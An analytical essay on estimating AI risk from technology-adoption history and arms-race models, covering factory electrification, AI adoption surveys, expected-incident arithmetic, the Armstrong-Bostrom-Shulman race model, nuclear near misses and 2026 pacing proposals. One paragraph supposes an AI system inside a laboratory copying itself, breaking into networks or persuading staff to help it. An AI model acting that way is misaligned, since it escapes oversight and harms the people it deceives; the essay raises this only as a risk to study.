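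It is hard to tell from the early part of such a curve where it will end. Gallup found that 21% of US employees used AI at work at least occasionally in 2023 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 53% used it at least a few times a year by the third quarter of 2026, also according to Gallup. If the earlier figure dates from the middle of 2023, both points fit a curve with a ceiling of 100% and an r of about 0.45, but they also fit one with a ceiling of 60% and an r of about 0.83. The two curves give 42% and 46% for August 2025, when Gallup's own figure was 45%, but they reach 81% and 59% by 2029.

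### Electric motors in factories

The standard example of slow adoption is the electrification of American factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power to each machine. When electric motors became available in the 1880s, many owners replaced the engine with one big motor but kept the shafts and belts, and gained little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the rest, and put up lighter single-storey buildings.

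Newport points out in *On the Dynamo and Email* that factories had all the parts they needed for this change at the turn of the century but took decades to make it. The economic historian Paul David, whose 1990 paper made the case famous, reported that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899 and about half by around 1920. Factory productivity surged in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations opened. Fitted to a logistic curve, David's figures give a growth rate (r) of about 0.15 per year, at which the electric share would take about thirty years to rise from 10% to 90%.

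Steam was also slow to pay off. According to the IMF's magazine (2025), its gains came only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. But other technologies spread much faster. The economist Zvi Griliches found in 1957 that Iowa farmers had gone from planting 10% of their corn with hybrid seed to planting 90% in about four years. Farmers could switch by buying different seed, without changing their fields, tools or routines. The economist Paul Krugman thinks electrification is a good example because it helped economists foresee the delayed payoff from computers, but he wants other episodes given equal weight. These include the boom after the Second World War, which had no radical new technology behind it, and the boom that computers brought in the 1990s, which ended disappointingly early.

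On the curve with a 100% ceiling, AI at work would take about ten years to go from 10% to 90%, between the times for the seed and the motors. This comparison overstates AI's spread, because David measured the share of factory power that came from motors, while Gallup counts anyone who uses a chatbot a few times a year. The share of working time spent using AI is closer to David's measure. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, gives a range of 0.5% to 3.5% of US work hours at a time when 40% of adults used generative AI.

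The electrification case also concerns how long benefits took to arrive, and harms may arrive sooner. Factory owners had to rebuild before electricity made them much more productive, but electricity could kill people without those changes, and overhead wires were already doing so in New York in the 1880s.

### From use to expected incidents

Adoption enters a risk estimate through a simple product:

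expected incidents = number of uses × failure rate per use

Suppose a country has a million firms, and each firm that adopts AI uses it 1,000 times a year. If adoption rises from 10% to 50% of firms, annual uses rise from 100 million to 500 million. The table shows the results for three possible failure rates, where a failure means an incident of a given severity. The last two columns assume that failures are independent.

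| Failure rate per use | Expected incidents a year, 10% of firms | Expected incidents a year, 50% of firms | Chance of at least one, 10% of firms | Chance of at least one, 50% of firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | 500 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 | 5 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.0% | 4.9% |

Exposure grows fivefold in every row, but the rows differ by a factor of up to ten thousand, and adoption data can't show which row is right. The data also don't measure how bad an incident could be. If the worst an AI system can do is send a wrong invoice, no amount of use will cause a catastrophe.

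If the sizes of AI incidents have a heavy tail, as those of wars do, wider use also makes the worst incident larger. With five times as many incidents, the largest in a typical year grows by a factor of 5^(1/α), where α is the tail exponent, defined as it is for wars and epidemics. That factor is five if α is 1, and about thirteen if α is 0.63, Cirillo and Taleb's figure for wars. Nobody knows the exponent for AI, or the size above which the pattern no longer holds.

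The failure rate may also change as use grows. US road deaths per mile have fallen by about 95% since the early 1920s, but miles driven have risen nearly sixtyfold, so about three times as many people die each year. If AI's failure rate fell by 80% while use grew fivefold, the number of incidents would stay the same. The failure rate could also rise, because late adopters may be less careful than early ones and people may move on to riskier tasks once the easy ones go well. Where many firms rely on the same software, a single fault can reach all of them on the same day.

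The example holds the number of uses per firm constant, which is unrealistic. Kemp reports in *AI Use at Work Rises* that 45% of US employees used AI at work in the third quarter of 2025 and 10% used it daily. A year later those figures were 53% and 16%. The share of employees using AI grew by less than a fifth, but the share using it daily grew by 60%, so counting users alone would understate the growth in exposure.

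### The case that slow adoption leaves time

The best-known argument from this history is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its transformative effects to take decades. They call AI "normal" but think it could matter as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and they don't assume that AI systems will stop improving. They argue that most of the limits on what AI can do in the world come from laws, habits, organisations and the need for real-world testing, rather than from the systems themselves.

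They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages: the invention of methods such as large language models, innovation (turning methods into products), adoption by individuals and firms, and diffusion, in which organisations and laws change to make full use of the products. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can go, and the earlier stages depend on feedback from the later ones. *AlphaZero*, a game-playing program, needed only three hours of training to beat every human at chess because it could practise against itself. *Lab vs. Life*, discussing the argument, notes that Waymo's self-driving cars took about two decades because engineers had to test each stage of development on real roads.

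Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. Hospitals have tried AI systems that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but Prospect reports that these systems often fail in real use. Doctors also face malpractice suits, professional codes and medical device regulation. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Official projections still show the profession growing for decades, and Narayanan knows of no particular ability that explains why.

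If that is right, people will have many chances to intervene between when an AI system gains a dangerous ability and when it causes large-scale damage. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend using that time to make society more resilient. They also think estimates of the probability of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) responds to arguments based on the speed of AI's spread by distinguishing deployment, which makes a product available, from diffusion, which depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. An American Medical Association survey found that a majority of doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently had only 200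 million a year later.

The example of doctors is good evidence. The ChatGPT example is weaker, since ChatGPT's growth picked up again and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Another of their examples supports the opposite view almost as well. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. Then GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, and use rose dramatically. Millions of people started using a more capable system without deciding to or learning anything new, because OpenAI had changed a default.

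Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be safe mainly because they think people can keep it under control without first making sure that it has the right aims. The guide separates this argument from their economic one, which is that better AI won't remove the barriers to adoption, and allows that a reader could accept either alone. Adoption figures bear on the economic argument. They could all match what Narayanan and Kapoor expect and still leave open whether people can control AI.

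### Reasons the delay might not protect anyone

A factory owner who wanted electric motors had to buy them, wire the building and move the machines. AI runs on phones and computers that people already own, and a developer can update it for everyone at once. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant deployment has removed one old delay, but think this has made diffusion only slightly faster. Neil Thompson, who studies the economics of technology at MIT, sees a bigger difference. In Mint's *Beyond the Hype*, an episode that the software company Salesforce sponsored, he compares AI's effect on work to that of computers in the 1980s, but says AI's is faster. He also says that most jobs are not fully automatable and that organisations are not ready for AI agents. Vinsel calls the adoption of generative AI so far totally normal and even boring.

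Another objection is that access can grow much faster than organisations change. Software companies are building AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, into operating systems and browsers, although TechSpot's *Everything is becoming agentic, and we're not fully ready for it* finds that only a small group of people make real use of them so far. Connecting an agent to an email account and a payment card takes minutes, and it can then read private messages and spend money immediately. Granting that permission may be enough for harm to occur, even though the owner's work won't become much more productive until it is reorganised, which is slow.

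The most important objection for catastrophic risk is that a dangerous system could do harm before anyone outside the laboratory adopts it. Its developers use it first, and it might then be able to copy itself to other computers, break into networks or persuade staff to help it. The expected number of incidents would still be the number of uses times the failure rate, but national adoption figures would not include these uses because they would take place inside one company.

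In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan debate whether the outside world holds back AI development. An agent that books travel has to learn from real failures, and people may not want it tested on them. But AI research is closer to chess than to driving, because a program runs or it doesn't, an experiment produces a score within hours or days, and no member of the public has to take part. If AI systems could do enough of this research to speed up their own improvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, the outside world would limit invention much less, though it might still slow adoption.

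Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would lead to superintelligence, since better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, likewise says that the framework holds unless such a discontinuity occurs. The blogger oliviahelens challenges the framework on this point in *AI is Not Normal Technology*. She accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

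The history of technology adoption covers tools that did nothing until people used them. It is therefore good evidence about how soon hospitals will rely on AI, but much weaker evidence about an AGI that can act without being adopted.

### What the 2026 figures measure

From December 2025 to May 2026, between 17% and 20% of U.S. firms used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By December 2026 the share had grown to about a quarter, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. If the share rose from 18% to 25% in a year and keeps following a logistic curve with a 100% ceiling, half of all U.S. firms will use AI by about the middle of 2029. That would complete the rise in the worked example, but a lower ceiling would delay or prevent it.

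In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking firms about AI used in "producing goods or services" and began asking about AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). About 9% of firms used AI in mid-2025 under the old wording, and about 18% did at the end of the year under the new one. Someone who missed the change would think that exposure had doubled in six months. The writer Dror Poleg, who charts the series, warns against reading the jump as pure growth.

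The choice of what to count matters about as much. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, but that these firms employed 32% of workers, because large firms adopt sooner. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a similar share of firms, while 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. Many small firms don't use AI, which lowers the share of firms, and some employees probably use it without their employer's knowledge. The share weighted by employment is the better starting point for calculating exposure, because a bank with 50,000 staff uses AI far more often than a bakery does.

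Firms have also become better at forecasting their own adoption. TechInformed describes a government study in which businesses in 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect such gradual, predictable growth.

Gallup's surveys suggest that more employees have AI at work than use it regularly or rely on it. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that 47% of employees in the second quarter of 2026 said their organisation had integrated AI tools, but only 15% used AI daily. TechRadar's *Is this the tipping point for AI at work?* reports that only about one in ten employees at organisations that had adopted AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. Even among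 frequent users, most told Gallup later in the year that AI had not changed how much they collaborate or how much mental effort their work takes.

Personal agents have spread much faster. Meta released Muse in September 2026, and *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as an agent that acts proactively on its user's goals. It can use email, a browser and payments, though some actions need the user's approval. Within a month and a half it had more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada, and more than a quarter of them had used it to shop, according to Marketing Brew's *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption*. The average purchase was above $200. If each of those shoppers made one purchase, users let the new agent spend more than $500 million in that time.

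But sign-ups overstate use. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported that, a few weeks after launch, just over 3 million people a week gave Muse at least one instruction. Only 23% of new users were still using it after 14 days, though this was better than the 16% average for its rivals. Eric Schmitt, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, thinks distrust could still stall the adoption of agents, and that a few regretted purchases would be enough to put people off. Muse is therefore evidence that some people hand over access quickly, but not yet that most people will, or that they will come to depend on it.

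The table sorts these figures by what they measure. None of them concerns invention, which researchers track with tests of ability.

| What it measures | Group | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | US employees whose organisation has integrated AI tools | 47% |
| Use | US firms using AI | about 25% |
| Use | US employees using AI at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Use | US employees using AI daily | 16% |
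| Use | People giving Muse an instruction each week | over 3 million |
| Dependence | Employees at adopting organisations who strongly agree AI has transformed work | about 10% |

The leading laboratories are much further along in adopting AI. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and neither includes a measure of how much slower the research would be without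 AI.

Narayanan himself says that software engineers and AI researchers are the first to face the question of how to adapt. They can test AI's work quickly, and they don't have to wait for a hospital board or a building contractor. If 88% of code changes still need a person, a rise in the remaining 12% would show that people were becoming less involved in building AI. This could happen while the share of ordinary firms using AI barely changed.

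## Arms races: the nuclear case and its near misses

The companies that use AI most heavily in their own research are also competing to build better AI. In an arms race, each side might prefer that everyone went slowly, but fears losing if it alone slows down, so both can take risks that neither wanted. The nuclear arms race is the best-documented example. It never ended in nuclear war, but it produced a series of near misses, which researchers have used to estimate a yearly risk of catastrophe.

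### How rivals trade safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe the process with a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the model has five parts:

- **Capability (c)** is how good a team is at building AI. It is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- **Safety (s)** is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).
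- **The winner** is the team with the highest c − s, because precautions slow a team down.
- **The chance of disaster** is 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.
- **Enmity (e)** is how much a team minds losing. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e is 0, it doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, each knows the other's capability, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader took every precaution, its score would be 0.8 − 1, or −0.2. The rival could beat that with a safety level just under 0.8, which would give it almost an 80% chance of success. That chance is worth almost 0.8 to the rival, while a safe win by the leader is worth only 0.5, so the rival skips some precautions and the leader has to respond.

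The rival stops competing only when the leader's safety level has fallen to 0.4. To win, the rival would then have to cut its own safety level below 0.2. Winning would therefore be worth less than 0.2 to it, while letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The leader wins with a 60% chance of disaster, although both teams would have been better off if it had won with full precautions.

In general, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Halving enmity to 0.25 in the example raises the leader's safety to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20%. A leader whose gap is at least as large as the enmity can take full precautions.

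The calculation is different if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each of n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. But it also adds a risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The expected gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), again up to a maximum of 1. The table averages the chance of disaster over all the capabilities teams might have, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

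| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Greater enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, while a higher μ makes it safer because a team then gains relatively little by skipping precautions. Extra teams usually add danger, but when μ is 4 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because the best of five teams is more likely to be strong enough to be careful.

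More surprisingly, in the first model the risk is lowest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities. Teams that know they are weak gamble, and teams that know they are level with a rival cut safety to get ahead. Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, reports a more mixed result from a related model. Some states discover that they are far apart in capability and compete less, while others discover that they are close and cut safety drastically. In this model, public knowledge is less dangerous than private knowledge, except when a small lead is nearly decisive. So it would be unwise to base a policy of secrecy on the first model alone.

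None of these percentages is an estimate for AI, because nobody has measured enmity or μ. The model also assumes that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster, which pushes the figures up, and that precautions always slow a team down. If customers and staff preferred careful developers, precautions could help a team win, and competition would make AI safer. The model does show that rivals who all want to avoid a disaster can still make one likely, even when they are all rational and well informed.

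### Safety work that speeds up deployment

When rivals are cutting corners, making the technology itself safer can fail to reduce the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows why, using a model of two states that can deploy a risky technology immediately or wait until they understand it better. If neither state is yet using the riskiest version, making that version safer may tempt them to use it. This is called risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster after fitting better brakes.

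For example, suppose a state can deploy a cautious version of a system with a 5% chance of disaster or a more powerful version with a 20% chance. It thinks 20% is too high and chooses the cautious version. Researchers then reduce the risk of the powerful version to 12%, which the state finds acceptable, so it switches. The powerful version has become safer, but the chance of disaster has risen from 5% to 12%. If the researchers had reduced the risk to 3%, the switch would have lowered the chance of disaster.

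Small safety improvements are therefore the most likely to backfire, but only where the remaining risk was deterring a state from deployment. If states are already deploying the most dangerous version, any improvement helps. For AI, we can't subtract the benefits of safety research from the total risk without considering how developers will respond.

Stafford and colleagues also find that a wider gap between competitors can make a race safer or more dangerous. When enmity is moderate, or the trailing state is not very capable, that state tends to hold back until it catches up, so a wide gap is safer. When enmity is high and the trailing state is only slightly behind, it may gamble on a risky version of the technology to get ahead, so the danger falls if it catches up. Anyone who wants to make the AI race safer by widening the leader's advantage needs to know which situation applies.

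### Racing against a rival that wasn't there

States often misjudge how far ahead their rivals are. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched *Sputnik*, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. In 1958, US intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap".

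The missile gap was in America's favour. By September 1961, after American satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, US intelligence estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four, while the United States already had dozens.

In the two-team example, a leading team that believed its lead in capability was 0.05 rather than 0.2 would cut its safety level from 0.4 to 0.1, raising the chance of disaster from 60% to 90%. Trager likewise notes that overestimating a rival can lead a state to invest too much in capability at the expense of safety. He illustrates this with the race for the first atomic bomb. Many scientists in the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, feared that Germany would get there first. By 1942, Germany had given up trying to produce a bomb during the war. When this became clear in late 1944, only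 one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left the project on moral grounds.

Correcting the mistake about Soviet missiles didn't stop the race either. The United States deployed 1,000 *Minuteman* missiles during the 1960s. In October 1961 it announced that it was ahead, and wanting to catch up was probably one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the next year. Better information can prevent a race from starting, but it may have little effect once armies, companies and politicians have a stake in a build-up.

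### Whether arms races lead to war

Political scientists have tried to measure how dangerous arms races are by counting how often they end in war. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. He estimated how fast each side's military spending had been growing before the dispute and multiplied the two rates, so that only a rapid build-up on both sides would give a high score. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 led to war, compared with only three of the other 71.

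Critics couldn't reproduce Wallace's index, and they suspected that a very fast build-up on one side could produce a high score by itself. They also found that he had split large wars into pairs of countries, so a single war between two alliances of three states each would count as nine wars. Most of his evidence came from the two world wars.

Diehl (1983), in a reply also titled *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to replicate the result for disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970 and found almost no relationship. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample combined different arms race measures with different lists of disputes and found a positive link in every combination. The link remained when she removed the contested pairs from the world wars. The table includes one of her counts, which uses Diehl's measure of an arms race on a larger set of disputes.

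| | War after an arms race | War without one | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 19 |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) | 1.9 |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 3.2 |

If arms races made no difference, chance would produce a gap like Diehl's about three times in ten, but one like Sample's only about three times in 10,000. Sample's figures are the best of the three to use. They suggest that a dispute is about three times as likely to become a war if the two sides have been in an arms race, but that about three-quarters of such disputes still end without war. None of the three counts supports the old advice that preparing for war keeps the peace.

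The link between arms races and war may not be causal. States often build up their forces because they already expect to fight, in which case the hostility explains both the arms and the war. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, responded to Sample by calling for research into whether the relationship is direct, indirect or spurious. If arms are only a symptom of hostility, a treaty limiting them would do little to prevent war.

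These studies also count disputes rather than arms races. An arms race that never produced a serious dispute does not appear in the table, so the 26% is not the chance that an arms race leads to war. It also does not measure the chance of an accident, which is the danger in the model of competing AI teams. The two risks can differ, as they did in the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly but both risked starting a nuclear war by mistake.

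### Two false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado and at the Pentagon showed a large Soviet missile attack on the United States. Missile crews went on higher alert, fighter jets took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Officers checked the satellites and radars that should have detected the missiles and found nothing, and the alarm was over within minutes. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system and caused the alarm.

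Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, was in charge of a satellite warning centre near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983 when the system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Relations were very tense, because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew the system was new. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and radar later confirmed that no missiles were coming. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

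The arms race made such mistakes more dangerous. A missile could fly from one country to the other in about half an hour, and one launched from a submarine could arrive sooner. Each side feared that a surprise attack would destroy its weapons on the ground, so each kept missiles ready to launch at short notice. This reduced the danger from a surprise attack but left leaders only minutes to recognise a false alarm, which is the same trade of safety for speed that the race model describes.

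### From near misses to a yearly risk

A count of near misses can be turned into a risk estimate with one multiplication:

yearly risk of war = near misses per year × chance that a near miss leads to war

Ten near misses in 50 years is 0.2 a year. If each had a 1% chance of leading to war, the yearly risk was 0.2%, rising to 2% if the chance was 10%. The table includes other values and shows how likely it was that all ten near misses would pass without a war.

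| Chance of war per near miss | Yearly risk | Chance of no war in ten near misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 99% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 90% |
| 10% | 2% | 35% |
| 25% | 5% | 6% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.1% |

The absence of a nuclear war is strong evidence against the bottom row but only weak evidence for choosing among the top three. Someone who started out thinking 1% and 10% equally likely should now favour 1% by about 2.6 to 1, which puts the yearly risk at about 0.7%. Survivorship bias is a smaller problem here than for extinction.

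The chance of war per near miss is therefore mostly a judgement, and well-informed people can differ by a factor of at least thirty. Kennedy's estimate for the Cuban missile crisis was at least one in three. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, took part in the same meetings and later thought the risk of nuclear war might have been as large as 1 in 100.

People can also disagree about how close the false alarms came to causing a war. In 1979 the officers had independent sensors to check, there was no acute crisis, and the procedures worked, so one could reasonably put the chance of war well below 1%. The 1983 case looks worse because so much depended on Petrov, who later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. But he had no authority to launch anything, and if he had reported an attack, his superiors could still have waited for radar confirmation. People who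 trust these further checks see near misses as evidence that the safeguards work, while others see them as evidence that luck played a large part.

The number of near misses is also uncertain. *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 report from the London research institute Chatham House, lists 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002, but governments may have kept others secret. A looser definition of a near miss would add many minor alarms and should lower the average chance of war per event, so an analyst can't combine one source's count with another's estimate of that chance.

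Future events may also differ from past ones because people learn from experience. Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link in 1963, after the Cuban crisis. After the 1979 alarm, the US Air Force built a separate testing facility so that exercises would no longer run on the live system. But in June 1980 a faulty computer chip that cost less than a dollar caused two more false alarms.

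Published estimates of the risk of nuclear war follow the same method with more steps. In a 2008 article, Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, counted three events in 50 years that could have started a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, or 6% a year. One of the three did start such a crisis, so he multiplied by a third. He then assumed a 10% to 50% chance that such a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same range for the chance that this would grow into a full-scale war. The result is between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. The 25-fold range comes entirely from the last two steps, for which there are no historical cases to count.

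Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler estimated in 2013 how often false alarms might cause a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Their central estimates were roughly 1% to 2% a year, with an uncertainty range spanning more than a factor of a hundred. Hellman's figure is for a different risk, that of wars that grow out of crises.

A near-miss estimate is still better than the fact alone that no nuclear war has happened, because it divides the problem into parts that people can examine separately and shows which part they disagree about. An estimate for AI would need a similar count of events that could have led to a stated level of harm, and the chance that each would have done so. Nobody can yet judge that chance for a future AGI even as well as Bundy and Kennedy could judge it for Cuba.

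### How far AI resembles nuclear weapons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works typically justify the comparison by noting that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, give states a strategic advantage and could cause global harm.

The differences are just as consistent. A nuclear weapon is a physical object with one main purpose, while AI is software with uses throughout the economy. Governments controlled nuclear technology from early on, but private companies lead in AI. AI also changes faster and is harder to monitor. The bombing of Hiroshima left little doubt about what nuclear weapons could do, whereas people still disagree about the danger from AI. Hatz finds that, for such reasons, scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms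 race, though they see signs of one in military AI.

Some of these differences make an AI race look more dangerous. Companies have commercial rivals as well as foreign ones, so there are more teams and more reasons to hurry. A stolen bomb design is useless without uranium or plutonium, but a thief who copies a trained AI system has the system itself. Other differences are reassuring. Developers can earn money from AI without using it against anyone, and everybody benefits if a rival cures a disease. In the race model, this lowers enmity.

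The reviewed works often treat nuclear history as a warning rather than a model to follow. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, in one interpretation because it would have preserved America's lead. The later Non-Proliferation Treaty was more successful, arguably because by then each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. This suggests that a leading country will struggle to persuade a rival to accept limits that preserve its lead.

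Hatz concludes that comparisons can be useful even where the technologies differ, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is reasonable for designing policy, but it doesn't help much with estimating a probability, which depends heavily on how similar the two cases are. Hatz's review also included only works that drew on the nuclear case, so it can't show how many researchers considered the comparison and found it useless.

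### Signs of restraint in 2026

Events in 2026 offer a more direct test of whether AI developers behave as the race model implies. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace AI development.

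In September, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies admit outside evaluators and that democratic countries coordinate limits on the pace of progress, then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He argued that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. On 29 September, Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on AI safety, which the president described as "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

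Anthropic then announced at the end of November that it was unilaterally delaying the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that a six-week delay is substantial, because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months.

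This is evidence against the crudest version of the race argument, in which nobody ever gives up an advantage. But it fits the model of Armstrong and colleagues quite well, since that model lets a leader use its lead to take precautions. A delay longer than Anthropic's lead, or evidence that rivals had slowed down in response, would be harder to reconcile with the model.

Outsiders also can't verify the delay. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic decides for itself when the safety work is good enough. Anthropic had also kept releasing new products in the meantime. However, in an October filing for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The delay is probably real, but it is unclear how much it cost the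 company.

OpenAI described a similar sacrifice in *People must remain in control of the future*, where Sam Altman and Greg Brockman say the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". They propose evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggest measuring progress with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had earlier proposed such limits without saying where the first should be or when it should take effect.

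Altman and Brockman also say that they increasingly make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and that shared standards would keep cautious developers from falling behind. This is the race model's mechanism described by two of the competitors, and it is good evidence that the pressure exists, though companies also benefit from rules that slow their rivals.

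Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks competition can also improve safety through a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a company's safety practices because they help it recruit staff. If that effect were strong enough, precautions would not be the handicap that the model assumes. Amodei says he has seen it happen repeatedly when candidates tell other companies why they turned them down. But he accepts that a leading company also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's approach encourages others to race towards superintelligence too, and that its safety standards are still badly inadequate.

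Governments have shown less interest in slowing down. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that the United States was leading China and should stay ahead, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". A spokesman for China's foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. Amodei himself says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and opposes a complete pause partly for that reason. In the model, people who think this way have an enmity close to 1, which makes a leader least willing to give up its advantage for safety.

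A slowdown in American AI development would not necessarily give China the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if their developers could not learn from American ones. If American companies held back new models, Chinese developers would have less to copy. The article therefore predicts that limits on computing power would shrink the American lead but not eliminate it, and that longer delays before release would shrink it even less. These forecasts rely on uncertain data and assume that copying explains much of China's progress. China is much closer behind than the Soviet Union was in 1961, so the rival is real this time, but American leaders may still be overestimating how much of their lead they would lose through restraint.

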